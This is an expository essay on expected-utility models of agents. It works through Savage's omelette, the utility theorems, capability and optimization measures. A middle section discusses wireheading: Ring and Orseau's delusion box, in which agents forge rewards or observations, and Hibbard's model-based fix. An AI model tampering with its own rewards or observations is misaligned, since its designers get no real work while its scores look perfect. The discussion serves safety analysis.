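# Expected-utility agents as formal models: action sets, utility over world states, and causal inference

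## The parts of the model, with Savage's omelette as an example

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose. It draws on philosophy, economics and statistics, and it has a standard formal model of an agent. The agent has an action set A, which holds the actions it chooses from. Its surroundings can turn out in various ways, and a complete description of one such way, at whatever level of detail the model uses, is a world state w. The agent has beliefs about what each action would bring about, in the form of a probability P(w | do(a)) for every action a and world state w. Lastly it has a utility function U, which gives each world state a number, higher for the states the agent likes better. (U takes states of the world as its input, which need not match the agent's impressions of them.) The agent then follows one rule:

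choose the a in A that maximises Σ_w P(w | do(a)) · U(w)

The sum is the expected utility of a, which is the average of U over the states the action might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The notation do(a) means that the agent itself sets the action, overriding whatever would usually determine it.

Agents that act more than once need a slightly larger model. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a recent version. The agent has a utility function over whole histories of the world and a world model, which describes the observations each hidden state produces and how states change under each action. As before, the agent maximizes expected utility, but it chooses among policies instead of single actions. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far.

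In everyday speech, calling an agent "capable" can mean that it has many options or that it understands what its options lead to. The model represents these separately, with the options in A and the understanding in P, so we can study how the agent's success changes when A grows, when P becomes more accurate, and when both change together. For a small enough problem, we can calculate this in a few lines of arithmetic.

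### The sixth egg

The usual small example of a decision problem is the omelette in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). A man comes into the kitchen just after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish making the omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and he must either use it now or waste it. The same chapter also describes a businessman buying property and a shopper preparing for a picnic, although Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, calls the omelette the only example in the book.

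Savage allows the cook three acts and tabulates what each leads to. He gives no utilities, so the numbers in brackets below are illustrative.

| Action | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (6) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (6) | five-egg omelette (7) |

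Suppose the cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.8. Then:

- bowl: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0
- saucer: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4
- throw away: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.2

He should reach for the saucer. Without a clean saucer, his action set would be {bowl, throw away} and his highest expected utility would be 8.0, so the saucer is worth 0.4 to him.

The value of having the saucer depends on p = P(good), the probability that the egg is good. The bowl has expected utility 10p, the saucer 6 + 3p, and throwing the egg away 7 − p. The bowl beats the saucer only when p exceeds 6/7, about 0.86, and throwing the egg away beats the saucer only when p is below 1/4. The saucer therefore adds expected utility only when p is between 1/4 and 6/7. The gain is largest, at 17/11 or about 1.5, when p = 7/11, where a cook without a saucer would be indifferent between the other two acts. Having the saucer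 never lowers the best available expected utility, because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the maximum over any of its subsets.

Savage uses "state" only for what the person is uncertain about and cannot affect, which here is the condition of the egg. He calls the entries in the table "consequences" and defines an act as a function from states to consequences. A world state w in the decision rule includes both a state and a consequence in Savage's sense, such as the egg being rotten and the breakfast being ruined. Breaking an egg does not make it rotten, so the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, apply to every row, and P(w | do(a)) is the probability of w's column.

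Savage explains how to expand this seemingly crude table to cover real decisions. If the cook does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelette, the world has four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. If a spoiled omelette would force a second decision about breakfast, "break into bowl" should be split into several acts, such as "break into bowl, and have toast if it goes wrong", so that each whole plan counts as a single choice.

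If fully applied, this would have the agent choose one policy now for the rest of its life, with every contingency foreseen. Savage calls the idea "utterly ridiculous" and adds that nobody can plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Levine makes the same complaint in modern terms, that the model assumes unlimited computing power, enough to update beliefs exactly and to maximise over a set of possible histories that grows exponentially. Savage's solution is to apply the rule to "small worlds", limited to the problem at hand, though he admits that he has no general criterion for setting the limits. The teaching notes *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* list some of what the omelette example leaves out, including the supply of dish detergent and the mood of the roommate who may have to do the washing-up. Their own version has two acts, using the same bowl (utility 5 if the egg is good, −1 if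 rotten) or a new bowl (4 if good, 3 if rotten), again with a 0.8 chance of a good egg. Both acts have an expected utility of exactly 3.8, so a roommate who minded the washing-up more would be enough to break the tie.

### Where the utilities come from

The cook plausibly prefers a six-egg omelette to a five-egg one, but that ranking alone does not justify writing 10 for the first and 7 for the second. If the 9 in the table were 7.5, the six consequences would stay in the same order, but the expected utility of using the saucer would fall to 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2, below that of using the bowl.

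John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a mathematician and an economist, dealt with this in the 1940s by looking at preferences between gambles. Their theorem is about lotteries, that is, probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes, and it assumes that an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
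- Transitivity: if the agent likes M at least as much as L, and N at least as much as M, then it likes N at least as much as L.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the agent's preference between them as it was.

If the axioms hold, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected u. The function is unique up to replacing u by au + b, where a > 0.

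The proof constructs u, and the omelette example shows how. The best consequence is the six-egg omelette with nothing extra to wash, and the worst is no omelette at all. By continuity, the cook finds each consequence in between exactly as good as some gamble between those two. A utility of 9 for a six-egg omelette with a dirty saucer means that he finds it as good as a 90 per cent chance of the best consequence and a 10 per cent chance of the worst. A utility of 6 means a 60 per cent chance of the best. By independence, he can replace the consequences with these gambles. Breaking the egg into the saucer is then as good as a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 chance of the best consequence, with the worst otherwise. The bowl gives a chance of 0.80, and throwing the egg away is as good as a chance of 0.62. Each of these chances is the act's expected utility divided by ten, and the cook chooses the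 saucer because its chance is the highest.

The uniqueness clause limits what the numbers can mean. Doubling every utility and adding 5 gives the three acts scores of 21.0, 21.8 and 17.4, but the choice is the same and the threshold is still 6/7. A score of 8.4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the saucer's gain of 0.4 is meaningful only on a fixed scale, where it is 4 per cent of the distance from no omelette to a perfect one. One cook's 8.4 also can't be compared with another's, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes this point about utilities in general.

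Why should an agent satisfy the axioms? For transitivity there is an argument from exploitation, which Levine also offers as a reason to expect utility maximisers to survive competition. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay to trade its way around the circle and end up poorer, holding what it started with. Independence is harder to defend. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard counterexample in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. One lottery pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The other pays $2,400 on every ticket. Many people take the sure $2,400. Now change both lotteries so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. Many of the same people switch, and prefer 33 chances in a hundred of $2,500 to 34 chances of $2,400. The first choice requires

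0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0)

and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both. Someone who finds the pattern sensible can give up independence. Or they can describe the outcomes more finely, so that getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a worse outcome than getting nothing when there was no sure thing to turn down. The second reply rescues the axiom, though it makes the theorem easier to satisfy and so less informative about anybody's choices.

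### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, but the cook isn't given the probability that the egg is good. Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. If the cook would rather bet on the egg being good than bet on it being rotten for the same prize, he thinks it is more likely to be good. Comparing bets on the egg with bets on long runs of coin tosses then gives his probability a number, because the outcomes of the tosses can divide the possibilities as finely as needed.

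Six postulates are enough for this when there are finitely many consequences. Preferences between acts must be complete and transitive (P1). States in which two acts have the same consequence must not affect the preference between those acts (P2, often called the sure-thing principle). The ranking of consequences must not depend on the state in which they occur (P3), and the size of a prize must not affect which event the person would rather bet on to win it (P4). The person must prefer at least one act to another (P5), and the states must be finely divisible, as with the coin (P6). Then there is exactly one probability function P over the states, and a utility function u, unique up to au + b as before, such that the person prefers the act f with the higher Σ_s P(s) · u(f(s)).

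Three acts are too few to support a result like this. Even if the cook's utilities are exactly those in the table, ranking saucer above bowl above throwing away is compatible with any p between 7/11 and 6/7. If his utilities are also unknown, the range is wider. Savage therefore requires preferences over every function from states to consequences. With two states and six consequences there are 6 × 6 = 36 such acts, and the cook can perform only three of them. The other 33 include the constant act that yields a six-egg omelette whether or not the egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu (2015) observe in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that this would take a miracle when one of the six eggs is bad. A full application would need more than 36 acts, because two states alone violate P6. It would add the coin tosses and every bet the cook could place on them.

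This is a problem because the theorem is supposed to derive beliefs from choices, and nobody can choose most of these acts. More careful modelling makes the problem worse, because P3 is plausible only if each consequence includes everything that matters to its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is drinking lemonade in hot weather. The full set of acts then includes one that delivers lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. Gaifman and Liu show that much of this requirement is unnecessary. For problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences, they need only two constant acts, one better than the other. If an act falls between those two, its utility is set by the probability of an event chosen so that the agent is indifferent between that act and getting the better constant act if the event occurs and the worse one otherwise. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction with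 events in place of given chances.

A model can fit an agent's preferences without describing its mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that someone could satisfy all of Savage's axioms while her preferences had little to do with what she believes and wants, but say the better explanation is usually that the derived P and u are her beliefs and desires. That seems right for a cook whose statements about the eggs match his bets on them, but less certain for an agent we know only by its choices.

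### Acts as propositions

Savage's setup also requires that the states not depend on the act. The omelette example meets this requirement, since whether the egg is rotten doesn't depend on what the cook does with it. But suppose a smoker deciding whether to quit defines the states by how long she will live. Her decision changes the probabilities of those states, so following the sure-thing principle can lead her to a bad choice. Savage would have her use different states, such as how her body is disposed to react to smoke. That may always be possible, but she has to know what her acts don't affect before anyone can use the theory to infer her beliefs.

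The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed an alternative in 1965 that avoids this. He treats everything as a proposition, including acts, which are just the propositions an agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways p might come true, weighted by how likely each is given p:

Des(p) = Σ_i Des(p_i) · P(p_i | p)

For "I break the egg into the saucer" this gives 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, the same as before. For "I go on smoking" it averages over lifespans, using the probabilities for someone who smokes. The smoker can therefore describe her problem as she sees it. The agent needs preferences only over propositions she considers possible, so she needs none about the miraculous omelettes.

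In exchange, Jeffrey gives up some uniqueness. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem, which allows a single set of preferences to fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. This will bother an economist who trusts only observed choices, but it may not bother someone who thinks beliefs are more than a summary of choices. For the decision rule used here, the more important difference is that Jeffrey's formula has P(w | a) where the rule has P(w | do(a)). The two are equal for the omelette, because the cook's choice is no evidence about the egg, but they differ when a common cause affects both the action and the outcome.

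### Capability

The theorems ask an agent to be consistent, and a consistent agent can be wrong. A cook who is convinced that the egg is good with probability 0.9 may satisfy every axiom above. Judging how well he does takes a separate quantity. Capability is the expected utility an agent really attains in a given environment, with the utility function held fixed. If P* stands for the probabilities that actually hold in the environment, and â for the action the agent picks by its own lights, then

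capability = Σ_w P*(w | do(â)) · U(w)

Regret is the gap between this figure and the expected utility of the best policy available.

Suppose eight in ten eggs from this carton are good. A cook who knows this and has a saucer attains an expected utility of 8.4. He could end up with 8.0 instead in several ways. He may have no saucer, or not think of using one. Either way, the saucer is missing from A, which contains only the actions he chooses from. He may believe that nine in ten eggs are good, in which case he estimates 9.0 for the bowl and 8.7 for the saucer, and uses the bowl. Or he may have the odds right but misjudge how bad a ruined breakfast would be, valuing it at 3 when his utility function assigns it 0. He then estimates 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 for the bowl, and again uses it. So capability can rise through more actions, better predictions of what actions do, or better evaluation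 of the predicted outcomes. In the last case, U stays the same and the agent's estimate of it improves.

The gains from these improvements are not additive. The table shows what a cook actually attains with different action sets and beliefs when the true chance of a good egg is 0.8.

| Action set | Believes P(good) = 0.9 | Believes P(good) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| {bowl, throw away} | bowl, 8.0 | bowl, 8.0 |
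| {saucer, throw away} | saucer, 8.4 | saucer, 8.4 |
| {bowl, saucer, throw away} | bowl, 8.0 | saucer, 8.4 |

The overconfident cook who has no saucer gains nothing if we only correct his belief, because the bowl was already his best option. Only giving him a saucer doesn't help either, because he is too sure the egg is good to use it. His regret then rises from 0 to 0.4, since he is now passing up a better option. He gains 0.4 if we both correct his belief and give him a saucer.

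In the middle row, an overconfident cook who can only use the saucer or throw the egg away attains 8.4. If he can also use the bowl, he attains only 8.0, because his mistaken belief makes him overrate that action and choose it. Adding an action can therefore lower the expected utility attained by an agent with wrong beliefs, even though it cannot lower the best expected utility available.

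## An agent that can alter its own observations: what utility ranges over

In the omelette example, an extra action lowered the cook's expected utility only because he had a mistaken belief about the egg. An extra action can also do damage when all the agent's beliefs are correct, if its utility function is defined on observations instead of world states. The decision rule applies U to world states, but a designer might use observations because they are all the agent can inspect directly.

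Suppose a kitchen robot gets a score between 0 and 1 for each breakfast, based on the image from a camera pointed at the plate. If the robot's possible actions include holding a photograph of a perfect omelette up to the lens, it will correctly predict that the photograph will score 1 and hold it up instead of making breakfast.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem using agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. As observations come in, AIXI discards the programs that would have output something else. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal, but no computer can run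 it exactly. Ring and Orseau allow any prior ρ over programs, so their arguments don't depend on AIXI's particular weights.

Write h for the history of actions and observations so far. The agent takes the action a with the highest value v(ha), where

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + max_a v(ha)

The first line averages over the observations o that might follow the action. The second line multiplies the utility of the history reached by a weight w, which depends on how far ahead that history lies, and adds the value of the best next action. The agent still maximises expected utility, but u is a function of histories, whereas U was a function of world states.

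The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment, called the inner environment. Each action now has two parts, an ordinary action and a program d for the box to run. When the inner environment outputs an observation o_e, the agent receives d(o_e). At first, d leaves observations unchanged.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and u(h) is the latest reward. If the box exists, the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1, and then expects the maximum value of u at every step. Working without altering its rewards earns the agent some average r̄ below 1. The value formula depends on the inner environment only through observations, so no loss there can count against using the box.

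The agent may be unsure that the box exists. If P is its probability that it does, using the box is worth at least P per step, counting the reward as zero if there is no box. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is 2/3, and with r̄ = 0.9 it is about 0.91. If the agent expects to earn r̄ from honest work whether or not the box exists, the threshold falls to r̄. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as their argument needs, so a high r̄ only delays the switch. An agent that earns 0.9 and assigns probability 0.5 to the box existing keeps working. If it learns more about its environment and becomes certain that the box exists, it stops working, so better causal knowledge raises the utility it attains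 but can leave its designers with nothing.

Ring and Orseau also consider three other agents, which differ only in u and in the weights on future steps.

A goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 once, when its observations satisfy some goal, and this utility is halved for each step of delay. Suppose the agent needs ten actions to reach the goal honestly, but the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal has length three, and a box may let the agent produce those observations directly. If P is the probability the agent assigns to the box working, honest work has expected utility 2^−10 and using the box has at least P · 2^−3. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/128, which is less than 1 per cent.

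A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. A good predictor makes about −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it has learned an environment q with prior ρ(q), or around 100 errors if the prior is 2^−100. Once the agent is convinced that there is a box, it can avoid most of these errors by having the box output a simple sequence. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker both stop observing the world when they use the box, because they must replace the observations themselves. The reinforcement learner can overwrite just its reward and keep observing the world.

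A knowledge-seeking agent has u(h) = −ρ(h), counted only once, a fixed number of steps ahead. It prefers histories that it considered improbable, because those eliminate the most candidate programs. The agent can't learn which of the environments containing a box it is in from output that it wrote for the box, so it goes back to observing the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed, and that it may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

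They argue for these results but do not claim to have proved them. They claim only that an optimal knowledge-seeker, which already knows its environment, will not use the box consistently. Its utility function is also of little use to anyone who wants a particular job done, because it favors whatever the agent has not yet observed.

### Utility over an inferred state

*Wireheading* is the usual name for this kind of short circuit, after experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed a way to avoid it while keeping ordinary goals. He starts with the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, and he judges that from his mental model of the house. Seeing happy dogs on television doesn't change his judgement, because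 he knows he isn't watching his kitchen.

A model-based agent computes its utility in two steps. It first finds the most probable model q of its environment given its history, by maximising P(h | q) · ρ(q). It then averages utility over the possible sequences z of hidden states in that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Hibbard's simpler example has a hidden variable s that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. At each step the agent guesses the next value of s and gets 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It normally observes s, but it can set a switch that makes it observe a value it chooses instead. With the switch off, it predicts s perfectly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. With the switch on, it no longer observes s and averages 0.5.

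If the agent's utility depended on matching its observation instead, it could turn the switch on and make itself observe whatever it had guessed. The same equations give its average utility in each case:

| A guess counts as right if it matches | Switch off | Switch on |
|---|---|---|
| the observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| the hidden variable s | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent whose utility depends on s leaves the switch off for two reasons. A forged observation does not change s, so the agent gains nothing from it. The forgery also destroys information that the agent needs for its next guess. The second reason disappears in a deterministic environment once the agent has learned an accurate model because, as Hibbard notes, it then no longer needs to observe anything.

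Hibbard proves that the agent won't change its utility function to get around this if it discounts the future at a constant rate, changes itself only for a strict improvement, and runs on a program that the environment can't read or write. The agent judges any proposed change by its current utility function, and by that standard it gains nothing by switching to valuing forged observations. Hibbard also shows that model-based agents avoid the box in two small environments, but he does not prove this in general.

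A drawback of the method is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model, so the function must contain descriptions that the agent can match to parts of whatever model it learns. In Hibbard's example, an agent that values John Smith's health has to find both John Smith and his health in its model. A description may match nothing, or several things. Hibbard accepts that the method therefore won't work in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work for agents that people build for the physical world, since designers know roughly what the world contains.

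The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair, and notes that this kind of failure is much simpler than wireheading. An inaccurate model can also lead an agent to delude itself. A kitchen robot that values real omelettes will still hold the photograph up to its camera if it believes that whatever appears on camera is on the plate. Better causal knowledge helps this robot, whereas it made the delusion box attractive to the reinforcement learner.

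### When the model changes

An agent that learns more can also lose the inputs to its utility function. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving its utility function with nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

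His worked example is a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc's solution is a map φ that gives, for each new cell, a probability distribution over the old ones. The utility of a new cell is the average utility of the old cells it corresponds to. A program searches for φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The best result from ten runs was:

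| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor therefore gets utility 1 and the other cells get 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell, the same map would give utility 1 to the new second cell and 0.503 to the middle one. The search arrived at 0.503 by comparing how the two models behave, which is no evidence about whether the designer would consider the middle cell about half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

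Defining utility over observations avoids the crisis, because the set of possible observations stays the same however much the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build agents care about the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate. The designer therefore has to choose between observations, which keep their meaning as the agent learns, and states of the environment, which are harder to fake.

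### The possible inputs

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies utility functions by their inputs. It draws a boundary between an agent and its environment. Observations enter the agent across this boundary, actions leave across it, and internal states such as memories are inside the agent. A utility function can take environment states, observations, internal states, actions or some combination of these as inputs. It can also take whole histories, as u(h) does in the AIXI formula. The table also shows how each kind of agent would treat a delusion box.

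| Input to U | Example | Delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | an agent that counts the paperclips in the universe | avoids it while it needs information |
| Observations | a video-game player that values the score it sees | uses it |
| Internal states | an agent that values only its own happiness | uses it if a forged observation makes it happy |
| Actions | an agent that values only twitching | indifferent, if the box doesn't interfere with twitching |
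| Whole histories | the knowledge-seeking agent | depends on the function |

An agent's behavior often doesn't determine what its utility function ranges over. Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality because she cares about the world. Her refusal is also consistent with caring only about her observations, if she intensely dislikes the observation of entering a simulation. In some simple cases, though, we can tell from behavior. If the whole environment is one switch, and an optimal agent toggles it at every step, the agent can't be maximizing a utility function over the switch's position alone.

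Hibbard's construction also shows that we can learn little about what an agent values from the formal type of its utility function. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the agent infers its model from the entire history, so a utility function that uses the model must also be a function of the entire history. The agent that values s and the agent that values only its observations therefore both have utility functions over histories, but these functions depend on the history in different ways.

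### Any behavior maximises something

If utility can depend on a whole history in any way at all, the model stops ruling anything out. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows this with a simple construction. Take any policy, so that we know which action the agent would take after every history h. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

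Over 100 steps the policy scores 100, and any agent that departs from it scores less. This applies to a rock as well as to a chess player. The rock's policy is to do nothing after every history, and its utility function gives 1 for doing nothing, so the rock maximises that function.

The construction can fail if actions affect how long the agent lasts. If a rock could extend its existence by 50 steps by moving once, it would lose 1 unit of utility and gain 50, so moving would give higher total utility. Assigning zero utility to every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this.

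The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't exclude such functions. If the world is deterministic, there are no gambles to compare, and the axioms require little more than transitive preferences. We can then give the highest rank to whatever history the agent brings about. Describing outcomes more finely reconciled the axioms with Allais's example, and this ranking takes that approach to its limit by counting every choice as a different outcome.

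Shah was responding to the argument that a very capable AI would have no inconsistencies that people could detect, that we should therefore model it as an expected-utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous. Shah objects to the last step. The danger comes from agents that pursue goals in the world, and an agent can have a utility function without pursuing such goals. People may well build goal-directed agents, but that is a separate argument about what people will do.

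One reply is to restrict what U can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers a deterministic world in which utility depends only on the state at some final time. Suppose an agent can reach any state from any other but always stays where it is. If it stays in A when it could have gone to B, A must be at least as good as B. It also stays in B when it could have gone to A, so the two must be equally good. The same applies to every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care which state it ends up in.

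With three states and one move, a policy assigns a destination to each of three starting points, so there are 3³ = 27 policies. Under Shah's construction, each is optimal for some utility function. If utility depends only on the final state, and the three states are not all equally good, the six policies that use all three states as destinations can't be optimal. Staying put everywhere is one of these six. If no two states are equally good, the only policies that remain are the three that go to the same state from every starting point.

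With ten states, restricting utility to final states excludes only about 0.04 per cent of the ten billion policies. Also forbidding ties in utility leaves ten policies. In this simple world, then, most of the predictive content comes from assuming that the agent is never indifferent between two states.

We also need to know the action set. A real rock can't move, so staying put is optimal for it under any utility function over final states. The theorem is informative only about an agent that could move and never does. It extends to policies that are close to optimal, but its proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state. Applying it also requires a reason to think the agent's utility depends on final states, such as training that grades only results.

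Another reply is to require simplicity. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* suggests calling an agent environment-based if that gives a simpler description of its behavior than the alternatives do. For an agent that can move in four directions on a 10-by-10 grid, a full list of moves takes 2 bits per square, or about 200 bits. If the agent always takes a shortest route to one particular square, we can replace the list with 7 bits to name that square, plus a fixed rule for finding routes. We can then also predict its moves from squares where we have never seen it. No such shortening is possible for an agent that moves at random. Nor does utility help describe the rock, since "it values doing nothing" is no shorter than "it does nothing". On this approach, a utility function is informative to the extent that it is shorter than the behavior it accounts for. Length depends on the language we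 choose for descriptions, and some ties remain, such as a thermostat that is equally simple to describe as valuing its sensor reading or its internal state.

We can also measure an agent's losses in money. If an agent pays to trade fruit in a circle, as in the argument for transitivity, we can see without knowing its preferences that it would have kept the same fruit and more money by not trading. If agents need money to keep trading, we can predict that few circular traders will be left in an old market. This prediction is about which agents survive, and it doesn't show that any of them is making a mistake. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares a creature that just twitches to an airline passenger. The airline might boast of having money-pumped her, but she isn't worried, because she got the trip she wanted.

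The AI Impacts essay answers Shah differently. Even if some utility function makes an agent's behavior coherent, that behavior can still be incoherent given the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. An agent that just wants fruit and money does badly by its own standards when it trades in circles, so it has a reason to stop. Someone who knew its preferences could then predict the direction in which it would change, even while its present behavior fitted no sensible goal. This prediction is weaker than the standard model's, but it applies to agents that are not yet optimal.

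### Language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues analysed language models' choices across a wide range of scenarios to check whether each model's stated preferences fitted one consistent utility function. They report that the fit improves as models get better at tasks. They also check whether a model values each gamble at its expected utility.

Shah's construction doesn't make this result trivial, because each option appears in several pairs. A model that chose at random within each pair of three options would produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, a quarter of the time. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and random choices would produce a consistent ranking only about once in ten million times. A good fit over many options is therefore evidence of some stable ordering behind the answers.

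Consistency in a model's stated choices is weaker evidence about how its preference ordering affects its behavior. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether language models are "merely parroting opinions" or have values that shape their decisions. A model could pick up a consistent ranking from its training text and repeat it in every comparison, but not use it when carrying out a task. To tell, researchers would have to fit utilities to the model's stated choices and test whether they predict what it does when its actions have consequences.

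## Picking the best of n actions from imperfect estimates

Once we fix a utility function, we can ask how much an agent gains from having more actions. For the cook's saucer, the gain depended on the chance that the egg was good. To answer this more generally, we have to assume something about how good the available actions tend to be. Suppose their expected utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can choose this mean and standard deviation without loss of generality.

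If the agent evaluates every action exactly, adding an action can't lower the maximum. The best of n actions is worth 0.56 on average for n = 2, 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Going from 10 actions to 100 adds 0.97, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73 for ten times the work.

The gain slows for two reasons. A new action helps only if it beats all the earlier ones, and the nth action has a 1/n chance of doing so. The margin also tends to shrink as n grows, because the tail of the normal distribution thins quickly. Most actions better than 2.5 are only slightly better. The second action has an even chance of beating the first, and when it does, it is better by 1.13 on average, which gives the 0.56. The 101st action has a 1/101 chance of being the best so far, and when it is, it is better by about 0.36, so it adds less than 0.004. Doubling the 2.51 would take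 more than two million actions.

These figures depend heavily on the normal distribution. Searching more actions helps much more when a few actions are far better than the rest. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n averages n/(n + 1), so the best of 100 already averages 0.99 and more actions can add almost nothing. If instead the chance that an action is worth more than x is 1/x² (for x above 1), the best of 100 averages about 17.7 and the best of 1,000 about 56.

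### Measuring the choice in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. It needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if the agent does nothing or acts at random. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* presents it, the optimization power of an outcome is

OP = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least as well)

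An agent that gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes has done something with a default probability of 2/8, which is 2 bits.

For the best of n default draws, we can calculate the average. Suppose each action leads to one certain outcome, the default is to take an action at random, and there are no ties. For a single random action, the default probability of doing at least as well is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Picking the best of n actions means picking the smallest of n such probabilities. The negative natural logarithm of a uniform variable has an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the time until an alarm clock with a constant chance of ringing goes off. The agent's score is therefore the time until the last of n clocks rings. The first clock to ring takes 1/n on average, the next takes a further 1/(n − 1), and so on up to 1 for the last, which adds up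 to the harmonic number H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

average OP = H_n / ln 2

The average score is 2.2 bits for n = 2, 4.2 for n = 10, 7.5 for n = 100 and 10.8 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about one bit, for any distribution of utilities without ties. An agent with only one random action scores 1.4 bits on average, so a small positive score is not evidence of optimization.

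The measure is only as good as the default distribution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the agent's favourite world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first would count as vastly more optimization, even though both are equally easy to press. A default that includes the buttons fixes this case, because an agent that presses one at random gets the favourite world half the time, which makes that outcome worth only one bit. But the commenter's broader complaint is that choosing the default is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and we have to know how hard it is before we can give it a default probability.

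Another commenter objects that someone who understands an agent completely will never be surprised by what it achieves, and so would have to score it zero. The reply in the same discussion is that the default describes what would happen with no optimizer present, so knowing that there is one doesn't change that probability. For the best of n draws, the default is clearly a single draw.

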